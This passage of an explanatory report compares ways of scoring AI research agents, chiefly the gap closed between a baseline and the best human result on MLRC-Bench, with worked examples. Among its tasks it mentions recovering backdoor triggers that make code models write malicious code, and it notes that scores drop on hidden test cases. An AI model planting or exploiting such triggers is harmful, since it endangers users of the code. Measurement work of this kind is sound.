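# Scoring AI research agents by the fraction of the gap they close between a baseline and the top human score

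## The agents, the baseline, the top human score and the formula

A research agent is a language model that works on a machine learning research problem on its own by proposing a method, writing the code and testing it. A program called a scaffold gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop of steps. Researchers measure these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. In one kind of benchmark, the agent gets an open research problem and a working solution, called the baseline, which it has to improve on with limited time and computing power.

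Results on such problems are hard to compare because the gains can be in different units. An agent might add two points of accuracy on one task and 0.03 on a rainfall forecasting index on another. One remedy is to report the fraction of the gap between the baseline and the best human result that the agent closed. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses this fraction as the main measure for seven tasks from competitions at recent machine learning conferences.

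### Machine unlearning, from start to finish

One of the seven tasks is machine unlearning. Suppose a company has trained a model on photographs of its users, and some of those users ask the company to delete their data. Deleting the files doesn't remove their influence on the model. The company could train a new model from scratch on the remaining photographs, but for a large model that takes a lot of compute. An unlearning algorithm is meant to use less compute by altering the trained model until it behaves like the model that retraining would have produced.

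*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition behind the task, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. The model predicts people's ages from pictures of their faces. The competition ran from September 11 to November 30 and had 1,121 teams by the end.

In the benchmark, the agent takes the place of a team and receives a written description of the problem, starter code with a baseline method, a trained classifier, the data to forget (the forget set) and the rest of the training data (the retain set). It can edit files only in the methods folder. It cannot change the evaluation scripts or see the test data. In the scaffold that Zhang and colleagues used, the agent alternates between written reasoning and actions such as opening a file, editing a script or running it, for at most 50 steps and 5 hours on this task. *MLRC-BENCH*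 gives two limits for the runtime of the method itself: half an hour in its overview table and 8 hours in its longer task description.

During development, the agent tries its methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and never on faces. The final test runs on Kaggle, the website that hosted the competition, and uses CASIA-SURF, a set of facial images sorted into ten age groups. A method that works only because of some quirk of CIFAR-10 will therefore do badly on the final test.

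An agent usually writes several versions of its code, so evaluators need a rule for choosing which one to score. Zhang and colleagues save a snapshot after every change, pick the one with the best development result and run only that one on the test data. They repeat the whole process eight times and report the best attempt. Inspect Evals' *MLRC-Bench*, a public re-implementation, keeps no snapshots and tests whichever method the agent ran last. Its developer checked two models and saw little practical effect from the change, because both tended to submit right after their first approach.

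What comes out is a single number, the raw score. For unlearning it combines two aims, forgetting and staying useful:

$$\text{raw score} = F \times \frac{\text{retain accuracy of the unlearned model}}{\text{retain accuracy of the retrained model}} \times \frac{\text{test accuracy of the unlearned model}}{\text{test accuracy of the retrained model}}$$

The two ratios lower the score of an algorithm that forgets by wrecking the model. F is the quality of forgetting, and it takes more work to measure. Training involves chance, so the organisers produce many unlearned and many retrained models. For each picture in the forget set they record how confident every model is in the correct label. Then they mount "attacks", simple threshold rules that try to tell from the confidence alone whether a model was unlearned or retrained. An attack can err in two ways, by taking an unlearned model for a retrained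 one (the false positive rate, FPR) or a retrained one for an unlearned one (the false negative rate, FNR). From the strongest attack they estimate

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

where δ is a small constant. If the best attack does no better than guessing, the two error rates add up to 1 and the estimate is close to 0, which is what good unlearning looks like. If it errs only 10% of the time in each direction (an invented case, with δ ignored), the estimate is log 9, or about 2.2, and the forgetting was poor. The organisers sort these values into bins, picture by picture, and combine them into F.

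On this scale, the baseline scores 0.0609 and the best human competitor scores 0.0985, according to constants that Inspect Evals publishes. It is hard to tell from a score of 0.075 alone whether an agent did well.

### The formula

Write a for the agent's raw score, b for the baseline's raw score and h for the top human score, meaning the best result that a human competitor achieved on the task. The gap closed is

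$$g = \frac{a - b}{h - b}$$

For the invented agent score of 0.075, with the published constants to five decimals,

$$g = \frac{0.07500 - 0.06086}{0.09850 - 0.06086} = \frac{0.01414}{0.03764} \approx 0.376$$

so the agent has closed about 38% of the gap. Many authors multiply by 100 and report a percentage, as Zhang and colleagues do.

A score of 0 means that the agent's result matches the baseline. An agent that returns the baseline unchanged scores roughly 0, and the developer of the Inspect Evals version found that many completed runs amounted to this. That version also records 0 for a run that crashes, which is a little odd because a crash then ranks above a serious attempt that scores just below the baseline.

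A value of 1 means that the agent matched the best human entry. The scale is linear between 0 and 1, so on the unlearning task every additional 0.001 of raw score adds about 2.7 percentage points (own arithmetic), whether the agent is near the baseline or near the top. Zhang and colleagues describe gains under 5% of the gap as comparable to the baseline, gains from 5% to 50% as notable, and gains from 50% to 100% as near human level. The invented agent would fall in the notable group.

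A negative value means that the agent scored below the baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a late-2024 model, scored −94.7% on unlearning in the best of its eight attempts, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.025 (own arithmetic). Its method first raised the target model's error on the forget set, then briefly retrained that model on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two separate phases kept the method from balancing forgetting and retention. Values can fall below −100%; for example, a raw score of zero on this task would give −162%.

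A value above 1 means that the agent beat every human in the competition. The top human score is the best result a human reached in the contest, and better results may well be possible. Zhang and colleagues call an agent that scores above 1 superhuman only if it also shows creative ability by coming up with novel ideas and making them work. The formula doesn't measure this second condition, which is a judgement about the agent's method.

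The formula has a convenient algebraic property. Suppose a competition changes its unit, so that every raw score x becomes cx + d, for some c other than zero. The constant d cancels in both differences, c cancels in the division, and g stays the same:

$$\frac{(ca + d) - (cb + d)}{(ch + d) - (cb + d)} = \frac{c(a - b)}{c(h - b)} = \frac{a - b}{h - b}$$

Accuracy as a fraction and accuracy in percent therefore give the same gap closed. The formula also works for error rates, where lower is better. If the baseline errs on 30% of cases, the top human entry on 10% and the agent on 25% (invented figures), both differences from the baseline are negative and g is 0.25.

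### Where the formula came from

The problem of incompatible units is older than language-model agents. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a platform for testing one learning program on many Atari video games, which count points in different ways. One of the paper's methods divided each score by that of an agent that presses buttons at random. In *Freeway* the random agent scores close to 0, so learning agents with 10 or 20 points got normalized scores in the thousands, while in *Asteroids* no learning agent got above 1. Adding a constant to every score in a game also changed the result. A second method placed each score within the range that 37 simple agents had achieved, which gives both a lower and an upper reference. The paper raised the possibility of adding an expert's and a beginner's scores to that set, but warned that human scores bring problems of their own.

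Three years later, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) used a human score as the top of the scale. In *From Pixels to Actions*, they presented DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned Atari games from screen pixels. They set random play at 0% and a professional games tester at 100%, and computed the other scores with the formula above. Researchers call the result the human-normalized score. It can be far below 0% or far above 100%. For the game *Double Dunk*, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists −16.0 points for random play and −14.4 for the human. On that scale, DQN's −21.6 points become −350%, and the best version of the paper's own program reaches 981%.

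The convention is still in use. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), scores of 0, 1 and beyond that range have the same meanings, although the formula divides by the absolute value of the gap. This matters only when the human scores below random play. In that case, the absolute value keeps an agent that beats random play from getting a negative score. In *ANO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare training algorithms by their normalized scores over 40 Atari games.

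From games the formula passed into research on training language models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in for that situation they let a weak model teach a strong one, in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher, and its performance is the lower reference.
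2. Let the teacher label new examples, mistakes included, and train a strong model on those labels.
3. Train the same strong model on correct labels. Its performance is the upper reference, or strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong performance} - \text{weak performance}}{\text{strong ceiling performance} - \text{weak performance}}$$

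*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports accuracies on a set of science questions of 64.7% for the weak teacher, 77.9% for the strong model trained on the teacher's labels, and 93.4% for the strong model trained on correct labels. Training on the teacher's labels closed 13.2 points of the 28.7-point gap, so the PGR is 46%. On another set of questions, one training method left the strong model below its teacher, with a PGR of −10.8%.

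Burns and colleagues intend the upper reference in PGR, the ceiling, to represent everything the strong model knows about the task, rather than human performance or a perfect result. A PGR of 1 would mean that using a weak teacher lost nothing, but the student in the science example would still get 6.6% of the questions wrong. When Zhang and colleagues define their own measure, they cite this work for the conversion, together with RE-Bench, an earlier benchmark that compares agents with human experts.

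Another variant, headroom closed, replaces the top human score with a perfect benchmark score. Suppose the baseline reaches 60% accuracy on a task, the agent 70% and the best human 80%. The agent has closed half of the gap to the human (10 of 20 points) but only a quarter of the headroom (10 of 40 points).

| Measure | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-normalized score (Atari) | Random play | Professional games tester |
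| Performance gap recovered | Weak teacher model | Strong model trained on correct labels |
| Headroom closed | Baseline | Perfect score |
| Gap closed | Baseline given to the agent | Best human competitor |

### Three ways to score the same run

Gap closed is one of three common ways to score open-ended research tasks. Another is to report the raw score, alone or as a ratio to some other score. The third is to turn results into rankings or into pass rates, the share of runs or tasks in which the agent reaches a set threshold.

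The three measures give quite different results for the invented unlearning agent, which has a raw score of 0.075. That score is 23% better than the baseline, where the best human's was 62% better, and it is 76% of the top human score. It closes 38% of the gap between the two. Zhang and colleagues also count a run as successful once it closes 5% of the gap, which here takes a raw score of about 0.063, so the agent passes, as would one that scored 0.064. The comparisons and the threshold score are this report's own arithmetic from the published constants.

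Researchers who have a normalized score do not always prefer it. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) computed PGR for several weak teachers, found no meaningful pattern in how it varied between them, and used plain test accuracy for the detailed comparisons. The figures from Lang and colleagues suggest how this can happen. When they replaced the weak teacher with a better one, the student's accuracy on the science questions rose from 77.9% to 88.1% under ordinary training, but its PGR fell from 46.0% to 44.8% because the better teacher also raised the lower reference.

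Rankings ignore how far apart the scores are. The invented agent would rank somewhere between the baseline and the winner, depending on how many of the other teams scored above 0.075. But a ranking can stay stable when the measuring procedure changes. Triantafillou and colleagues tried several versions of their evaluation, some of which needed much less compute than others, and the order of the leading methods remained stable.

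## The case for scoring agents by the gap they close

For a single task, an agent's raw score and the winner's score would be enough. Measuring the gap closed becomes useful when a benchmark has several tasks and its developers want one figure for each agent. Zhang and colleagues adopted the measure because, in their view, competitions differ in difficulty and official baselines differ in strength, so the same improvement over the baseline can be impressive in one competition and negligible in another.

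### From incompatible units to one scale

Averaging raw scores across tasks can be misleading, as Atari games show. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores for 26 games. In *Pong*, random play averages −20.7 points and the professional human 14.6, a gap of 35.3 points. In *Private Eye*, the two figures are 24.9 and 69,571.3. An agent that closes 1% of the gap in *Private Eye* gains about 695 points, nearly twenty times the whole gap in *Pong* (own arithmetic). An average of raw points over the two games would in effect measure only performance in *Private Eye*.

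Dividing an agent's improvement by the baseline's score cancels the unit, but it doesn't account for how far the best human got above the baseline. Zhang and colleagues publish these percentages too. The model gemini-exp-1206, an experimental Google model from late 2024, beat the baseline by 80.4% on a task about hidden triggers in code-writing models and by 3.5% on machine unlearning, so the first result looks more than twenty times as good. But the best human beat the baseline by 621.3% on the trigger task and by 61.9% on unlearning. The agent therefore closed 12.9% of the gap on the trigger task and 5.6% on unlearning, which makes the first result just over twice as good.

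The two measures have a simple relation. With a for the agent's score, b for the baseline's and h for the top human score, as before,

$$g = \frac{a-b}{h-b} = \frac{(a-b)/b}{(h-b)/b}$$

Gap closed is therefore the agent's percentage improvement divided by the best human's. A weak baseline inflates both, and much of the inflation cancels.

A percentage over the baseline also depends on where the scale starts. Gap closed, as shown earlier, stays the same when every raw score x becomes cx + d. The percentage over the baseline survives only the multiplication:

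$$\frac{(ca+d)-(cb+d)}{cb+d} = \frac{c(a-b)}{cb+d}$$

This equals (a − b)/b for every agent only if d is zero. That has some practical importance because one of the MLRC-Bench competitions, on learning from few examples, adjusts accuracy for what random guessing would achieve. In an invented example with five classes, guessing gets 20% right. Suppose the adjustment subtracts those 20 points and divides by the remaining 80. A baseline at 30% accuracy, an agent at 40% and a top human at 60% become 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent's improvement over the baseline rises from 33% to 100%, although its predictions are the same, while the share of the gap it closes is a third on both scales.

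Defenders of the measure also value partial credit. Zhang and colleagues report 49 results, for seven agents on seven tasks, and the highest is 47.5% of the gap. If a benchmark counted a task as solved only when the agent matched the top human, all 49 would be failures, and an agent that got almost halfway would score the same as one that returned the baseline. A lower threshold would tell those two apart, but somebody has to choose it, and it treats every result above it alike. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument from engineering practice in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks. They use continuous scores without a pass mark because a solution can pass every correctness check and still have room to improve.

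The top of the scale is also a result that a human has reached on the same problem, so it must be attainable, whereas a perfect benchmark score may not be.

Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach with evaluations in which an agent writes a whole research paper and a language model grades it. They object that such grading has no objective baseline. To test whether a judge's opinion could replace measured results, they had OpenAI's o1 model rate the agents' solutions. Its ratings for innovativeness had almost no correlation with the solutions' actual performance (−0.06). This is a fairly good reason to measure results rather than ask a judge, but a weaker reason to choose gap closed in particular, because raw scores and rankings also measure results.

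### The seven competitions

Competitions suit the measure because the organisers have already chosen a metric and written a baseline. Human teams have also competed, so nobody has to recruit experts to obtain a top human score.

Zhang and colleagues screened competitions from recent conferences and workshops on machine learning, language processing, data mining and computer vision. They wanted problems that call for a new method and that a long search over settings, a standard algorithm or a reworded prompt can't solve. They also needed public starter code, data splits and evaluation procedures that others could run at a manageable cost. Seven competitions remained after they excluded many others because newer models had more or less solved the problem, the evaluation data was missing, or the organisers had judged entries by qualitative criteria.

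| Task and venue | What the method has to do | Raw score | Top human's gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM merging (NeurIPS 2024) | Combine specialised language models into one generalist | Accuracy and text overlap | 68.2% |
| Backdoor trigger recovery (NeurIPS 2024) | Find the hidden phrases that make a model write malicious code | Recall and success rate of the recovered triggers | 621.3% |
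| Temporal action localisation (ECCV 2024 workshop) | Mark where actions start and end in short videos, and name them | Mean average precision | 284.6% |
| Rainfall prediction (NeurIPS 2023) | Forecast rain in Europe from coarser satellite images | Critical success index | 212.0% |
| Machine unlearning (NeurIPS 2023) | Remove the influence of some training data from a model | Forgetting quality and accuracy | 61.9% |
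| Next product recommendation (KDD Cup 2023) | Predict which product a shopper will turn to next | Mean reciprocal rank | 412.6% |
| Cross-domain meta-learning (NeurIPS 2022) | Learn new image classes from 1 to 20 examples each | Accuracy adjusted for guessing | 304.5% |

The last column supports the claim about baselines. The best human beat the unlearning baseline by 62% and the trigger baseline by ten times as much. This difference comes partly from the strength of the baselines, partly from the problems and partly from the metrics, and the percentages alone don't show how much each contributes.

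The developers plan to add new competitions and retire tasks once agents' scores saturate. They also hope that using recent competitions will make agents less likely to recite solutions from their training data. Winning teams often have to publish a report, but their code may never become public. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a detailed report can be enough to rebuild a method.

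### The rules for the agents

Each task comes with a written description, starter code in a standard layout and, optionally, ideas from the research literature or the reports of leading teams. One command runs a method on the development or test data. The file restrictions and the rule for choosing which version to test are the same as for unlearning.

Zhang and colleagues used the competition's original test data wherever they could, either on their own machines or through the online leaderboard. Elsewhere they divided the existing development data into new development and test sets, reproduced the top human solution if it was available, and scored it on the new test set. The formula requires the agent and human scores to come from the same test set. If the human's came from an easier one, the difference would raise h, and the agent would seem further behind than it was.

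The agents worked under fixed limits:

- An attempt ended after 50 steps or 5 hours. Rainfall prediction had 100 steps and 10 hours, because its baseline takes longer to train.
- The agent's method could run for half an hour on five of the tasks, for an hour on LLM merging and for three and a half hours on meta-learning.
- LLM merging, trigger recovery and rainfall prediction ran on a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory, and the other four tasks on one with 16 GB.

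The limits on a method's runtime and memory stop an agent from raising its score by using more computing power. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks often left these limits unspecified.

The main scaffold was MLAB, a general-purpose program from an earlier benchmark, MLAgentBench. Another scaffold, AIDE, suits single-file solutions with tabular output, as in typical Kaggle contests, and would have needed substantial changes to handle projects that span many files. MLAB ran with five models: gemini-exp-1206, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, o3-mini (at its high setting) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o also ran with ideas from human researchers and, separately, with ideas from Chain-of-Ideas, an agent, run here with o1, that reads the literature and proposes research directions.

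The published results count only the best of each configuration's eight attempts at a task, so they are better than those of a typical attempt.

### What the agents achieved

These are the percentages of the gap that the five models closed with MLAB:

| Task | gemini-exp-1206 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal action localisation | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
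| LLM merging | 5.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 5.0 |
| Meta-learning | −1.1 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 | −4.9 |
| Product recommendation | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Rainfall prediction | 43.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 25.1 | 14.6 |
| Machine unlearning | 5.6 | 6.2 | −18.0 | 3.6 | −94.7 |
| Backdoor trigger recovery | 12.9 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 39.9 |
| **Mean** | **9.3** | **6.3** | **5.4** | **4.2** | **−5.2** |

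The best mean, 9.3%, became the headline result. The five models came out between mid-2024 and early 2025, so the table is useful for studying the metric but is weak evidence of what agents can do today.

Interpreting gemini-exp-1206's seven raw scores on their own requires knowledge of seven research fields. Percentage improvements over the baseline are easier to read, but on their own they make the agent's progress look better than it is. The agent beat the baselines by 25.0% on average, while the best humans beat them by 280.7%. Gap closed includes the comparison with humans in each task's score.

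Scoring by the gap closed can also change which of two results looks better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the baseline for product recommendation by 12.3%, while GPT-4o with ideas from Chain-of-Ideas beat the unlearning baseline by 7.3%. But the best human had improved product recommendation more than fivefold, so Claude closed 3.0% of the gap there, while GPT-4o closed 11.8% of the gap on unlearning. The GPT-4o result is stronger if we are judging how near each agent came to the best human work on its problem.

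A common scale also lets researchers ask general questions about agents, such as whether extra ideas help them. GPT-4o closed an average of 5.4% of the gap with MLAB alone, 3.5% with human ideas added, and 7.1% with ideas from Chain-of-Ideas. Zhang and colleagues conclude that extra ideas do not reliably help, and that agents have trouble carrying out a good idea they are given. This is plausible, but the means are weak evidence for it. Human ideas lowered GPT-4o's rainfall result from 47.5% to 12.3%, which pulled the mean down by about five points (own arithmetic), but they raised its unlearning result from −18.0% to 6.8%. They also increased the share of attempts that closed at least 5% of the gap.

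The headline figure for gemini-exp-1206, an average of 9.3% of the gap closed, comes mostly from one task. Its results on the seven tasks add up to 65.1 points, and rainfall prediction supplies 43.1 of them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that agents did well there because similar solutions are easy to find online, and they attribute the good results on trigger recovery to a baseline that did little better than guessing. On the other five tasks, the agent's results lie between −1.1% and 5.6%, so the average is correct but doesn't describe how the agent did on a typical task. The choice of measure also affects how the models rank, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the highest mean improvement over the baseline but the lowest mean gap closed.

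### Later runs of MLRC-Bench

No public MLRC-Bench results appear to exist for models from late 2025 or 2026. A Stanford University database holds a copy of the results by Zhang and colleagues, with seven agents under coded names. It combines the two published measures, percentage over the baseline and gap closed, into one figure per agent. The average of the two measures for each of the seven original configurations matches one of these figures to within 0.001 (own arithmetic), so the coded agents are almost certainly the original configurations.

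The only partial repeat uses an old model. The developer of the Inspect Evals version of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues reran GPT-4o on six tasks, leaving out rainfall because its data was no longer available. The best results range from −3.4% to 2.0% of the gap, with a mean of about −1%. In the original experiment, GPT-4o's mean on the same six tasks was −1.6% (both means were calculated for this report). In both runs, GPT-4o did no better than the baselines on average across these six tasks, so its original mean of 5.4% depended on the rainfall task.

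The agreement is much weaker on individual tasks. GPT-4o's result fell from 10.4% to −0.3% on trigger recovery and rose from −18.0% to −3.4% on unlearning. Some of these differences may be due to chance. The new version also tests the agent's last method instead of its best one, and it uses a different helper model to edit the code because OpenAI had withdrawn the original.

### Later benchmarks with a similar scale

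Several benchmarks from 2026 score agents by their position between two reference points, but most use something other than a competition winner's score as the upper point. AIRS-Bench, for example, consists of 20 machine learning tasks from recent papers and gives the agent no baseline code. According to *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), its scale runs from 0 for the worst score of any tested agent to 1 for the best published result at the time of the benchmark's release. Before placing an agent on this scale, the developers take the logarithm of each score's distance from a perfect result, so halving the error from 2% to 1% raises the agent's score as much as halving it from 20% to 10%. Changing the unit of measurement still doesn't affect the score, because multiplying every distance by a constant adds the same amount to every logarithm, and that amount cancels when one logarithm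 is subtracted from another.

*NatureBench* (2026) likewise measures coding agents against the best published results, taken from papers in the *Nature* family of journals. The argument is again that a normalized gap puts different units on one scale, here error sizes, correlations and classification scores. A run without a valid submission gets −1, so a crash doesn't outrank a near miss, as it does in the Inspect Evals version of MLRC-Bench.

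A scale that ends at the best human result has no room for agents that beat it. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves room for them. Each of its 140 tasks comes with at least three strong methods by human researchers, and the agent can read the code for all of them. The worst of these methods scores 0 and the best scores 0.5, which leaves the upper half of the scale for methods that beat the best human design. The drawback is that the scale is curved, so equal gains in the raw score no longer earn equal credit. Lyu and colleagues found that the leading models of spring 2026 were still far from reliably matching the human methods.

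*FML-bench* (2026) keeps the baseline at 0 but uses no human result. It divides the agent's gain by the full theoretical range of the metric, which for accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and counts any loss as 0. Suppose again that the baseline reaches 60% accuracy, the agent 70% and the best human 80%. The agent has closed half of the gap to the human, but *FML-bench* would give it 0.10, even if the best human had reached only 71%. This measure doesn't require a trustworthy human score, but its result no longer reflects how much people have managed to improve on the baseline.

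*Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACES, one of two other benchmarks that set the top of the scale at an estimate of the best attainable result. Its research problems come from medicine, AI and other fields. A trivial baseline scores 0 and the estimated best scores 1. A run is void if a check finds that the agent had access to leaked answers.

OWE-Bench applies the gap formula directly, with its starting solution as 0 and a performance ceiling as 1. Cole and colleagues cite the Atari score and RE-Bench as models for it. The ceilings come from quite different places:

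- Six are exact answers, such as solving every puzzle in a chess set.
- Six are engineering limits, such as the fastest speed that a graphics processor could in theory reach.
- Four lie slightly beyond the best known result.
- Eight come from a model or a reference solution that indicates what is attainable.
- Two are targets that the task authors chose.

Cole and colleagues accept that some of these ceilings may be unreachable and that agents may exceed others, and they warn against reading the scores as percentages of human ability. They also clip scores to the range 0 to 1, so a result like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −94.7% on unlearning would count the same as an unchanged baseline.

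In Cole and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of fourteen models, 54.6%, and GPT-6 Astra came second with 44.2%. These figures can't be compared with the 9.3% from MLRC-Bench to get a rate of progress, because only six of the 26 tasks concern machine learning, the ceilings are of a different kind, and Cole and colleagues average eight attempts while Zhang and colleagues take the best. To keep the benchmark hard, Cole and colleagues also sent a task back if a leading agent closed, on average over three attempts, two-thirds of the gap between baseline and ceiling. They acknowledge that this partly explains the low scores.

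Besides ranking models, researchers can use a common scale to measure how much scores drop on hidden test cases. On 21 OWE-Bench tasks, Cole and colleagues scored each solution twice by the same rule, on the cases the agent could test against and on hidden ones. Every model scored lower on the hidden cases, by 18 points on average. They could average that drop over tasks as different as aircraft design and language-model training because each score was already a fraction of the distance between the task's baseline and its ceiling.

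## The case for raw scores, pass rates and rankings

Converting a raw score into a share of the gap makes the result depend on two other numbers, the baseline's score and the top human score, and on the people who chose them. Raw scores, ratios, pass rates and rankings each avoid part of this dependence.

### Raw scores

An agent's raw score depends only on its method and the test. Suppose a new team enters the unlearning competition and reaches 0.1200 (an invented figure), well above the previous best of 0.0985. The invented agent with a raw score of 0.075 is the same as before, but the share of the gap it closes drops from 38% to 24%:

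$$\frac{0.07500-0.06086}{0.12000-0.06086} = \frac{0.01414}{0.05914}\approx 0.239$$

Anyone who wants to compare old and new agents now has to recompute the earlier percentages. They need the reference scores in their original unit, which benchmark papers don't always print. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give only percentages in their main result tables.

Specialists can also interpret a raw score directly. A meteorologist who works with the critical success index, the metric of the rainfall task, has some idea from the value alone whether a forecast is good enough to use. A figure such as 47.5% of the gap between two competition entries doesn't help them judge this.

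*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, which preferred accuracy to the performance gap recovered (PGR), shows how the two can diverge. In one experiment, three weak teachers each trained the same strong model, Llama 2 70B, on grade-school mathematics problems. These are the results for the best student of each teacher:

| Weak teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 25.2% | 60.1% | 75.7% |
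| Llama 2 7B | 33.8% | 63.8% | 78.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 71.4% |

(The accuracies imply a PGR of 74.7% for Gemma, so the published 75.7% is probably an error.) The student's accuracy rises with the quality of the teacher, but PGR rises and then falls, and the most accurate student has the lowest PGR. The strong model trained on correct labels reached about 72% (own arithmetic), so the gap to recover was only 12.4 points with Mistral as the teacher, compared with 38.1 with Llama 2 7B. One more percentage point of student accuracy therefore adds 8 points of PGR with Mistral and 2.6 with Llama 2 7B.

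On a harder set of 500 competition problems, plain training on Gemma's labels produced a student with 10.0% accuracy, against 11.6% for Gemma itself. The difference is only eight questions, but the PGR of −25.8% makes it look much larger.

PGR is still useful despite these figures, because it measures something different. Accuracy shows which student is best, but finding out how much of the strong model's ability a weak teacher can bring out requires subtracting what the teacher already had. By that measure, Mistral's student gained 9 points over its teacher, while Gemma's gained 35.

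The main reply to defenders of raw scores is that a benchmark with seven unrelated tasks can't rely on them, because each task's scores are in different units. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* could fall back on accuracy because every model it compared took the same test. Raw scores are also comparable only while the test stays the same. Where Zhang and colleagues had to build a new test set, an agent's raw score couldn't be compared with those on the competition's leaderboard.

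Nothing prevents a benchmark from publishing raw scores and both references next to its normalized score. Readers could then compute whichever measure they preferred.

### Ratios to the best known result

A ratio needs one reference score instead of two. It divides the agent's raw score a by the best known score h, so 1 means the agent matched the best result. This helps when a benchmark gives the agent no baseline, or when several baselines would be equally defensible. The ratio also stays moderate when the baseline and the best result are close together, whereas gap closed divides by their difference and can become very large.

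*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses this ratio for a benchmark built from five papers that received distinctions at machine learning and language processing conferences in 2025. Each task includes a paper's data, evaluation code and baseline methods but leaves out the method the paper proposed, so the agent has to come up with its own. Most of the experiments used GPT-5, a model from August 2025, with three runs per task and a limit of 12 hours and $10 in model fees per run.

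In the best of three runs, the agent's ratios were 0.94 for continual learning (learning new classes without forgetting old ones), 0.96 for matching images with text, 1.07 for explaining predictions about time series, 0.49 for language processing in materials science and 0.34 for reinforcement learning. The average of 0.76 might suggest that the agent gets three-quarters of the way to published research.

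But Garikaparthi and colleagues point out that many of the ratios above 0.9 come from results below the baseline the agent was given at the start. This happened on two of the five tasks, continual learning and image–text matching, as the raw scores in the table show. The table uses one metric per task, and the last three columns are this report's own calculations, so the ratios differ a little from the published ones, which cover two metrics on most tasks.

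| Task and metric | Baseline | Agent, best of 3 | Paper | Agent's ratio | Baseline's ratio | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning, accuracy | 86.75 | 80.42 | 88.01 | 0.91 | 0.99 | −502% |
| Image-to-text retrieval, recall | 60.65 | 58.95 | 63.35 | 0.93 | 0.96 | −63% |
| Time series, explanation score | 0.448 | 0.589 | 0.463 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 940% |
| Materials science, macro-F1 | 84.40 | 41.85 | 85.35 | 0.49 | 0.99 | −4,479% |
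| Reinforcement learning, return | 3,395 | 1,407 | 4,102 | 0.34 | 0.83 | −281% |

An agent that returned the baseline unchanged would score between 0.83 and 0.99 on these five metrics. On four of them, all progress falls within the last few hundredths of the scale. Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Opus 4.5, and it scored 0.985 on continual learning. The baseline's own ratio is about 0.99, so the agent's score is close to the state of the art without showing any improvement over the baseline.

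A simple invented case shows the arithmetic. The baseline scores 0.80, the best known result is 0.85 and the agent scores 0.78. Then

$$\frac{a}{h} = \frac{0.78}{0.85} \approx 0.92 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g = \frac{0.78-0.80}{0.85-0.80} = -0.40$$

The agent made the solution worse, and its ratio is still 0.92. The baseline's ratio is 0.94. Dividing the top and bottom of the gap formula by h gives the connection between the two measures:

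$$g = \frac{a/h - b/h}{1 - b/h}$$

Gap closed is the ratio of the agent's score to the top human score, rescaled so that the baseline is at 0 and the top human score stays at 1. A benchmark that reports ratios can therefore fix most of the problem with them by also reporting the baseline's ratio.

The last column of the table also supports the case for ratios. In materials science, less than one point separates the baseline from the paper's method, so a failed run there counts as −4,479% of the gap closed, which would dominate any average over the five tasks. A ratio of 0.49 describes the same run sensibly. Gap closed works much better when the reference score is well above the baseline. In the MLRC-Bench competitions, the top human beat the baseline by at least 62%, while in ResearchGym the papers improved on the strongest earlier method by between 1% and 21% on these metrics (own arithmetic),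 which is typical of research papers.

Ratios have another weakness: they depend on how the metric is expressed. In the earlier invented case, the baseline errs on 30% of examples, the agent on 25% and the best human on 10%. The agent closes 25% of the gap whether the metric is accuracy or error rate, but its ratio to the best human changes. With accuracies of 75% and 90%, the ratio is 0.83. With error rates, it is 2.5, or 0.4 if inverted so that higher is better.

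### Pass rates and the eight levels

Garikaparthi and colleagues also count the runs in which the agent beat the strongest baseline on the main part of the task, and find 1 of 15. That run was on the time series task, where the agent also beat the paper's result. The agent beat the baseline by 11.5% on average over two metrics, but fell short of it on one of them (0.525 against 0.573).

This pass rate shows whether an agent can produce a useful result at all and how often it does, both of which someone planning to use the agent is likely to want to know. The best of several runs shows only whether it can. On continual learning, the agent's best run reached an accuracy of 80.4%, but its mean over three runs was 30.8%. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe this as a gap between capability and reliability.

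Pass rates are imprecise when there are few runs. With one success in 15 runs, the 95% interval for the true success rate is from under 1% to about 32% (own calculation, assuming each run is equally likely to succeed). A measure that uses the size of each result can sometimes provide more information from the same number of runs.

Zhang and colleagues use a finer version of the same idea and sort every run into one of eight levels:

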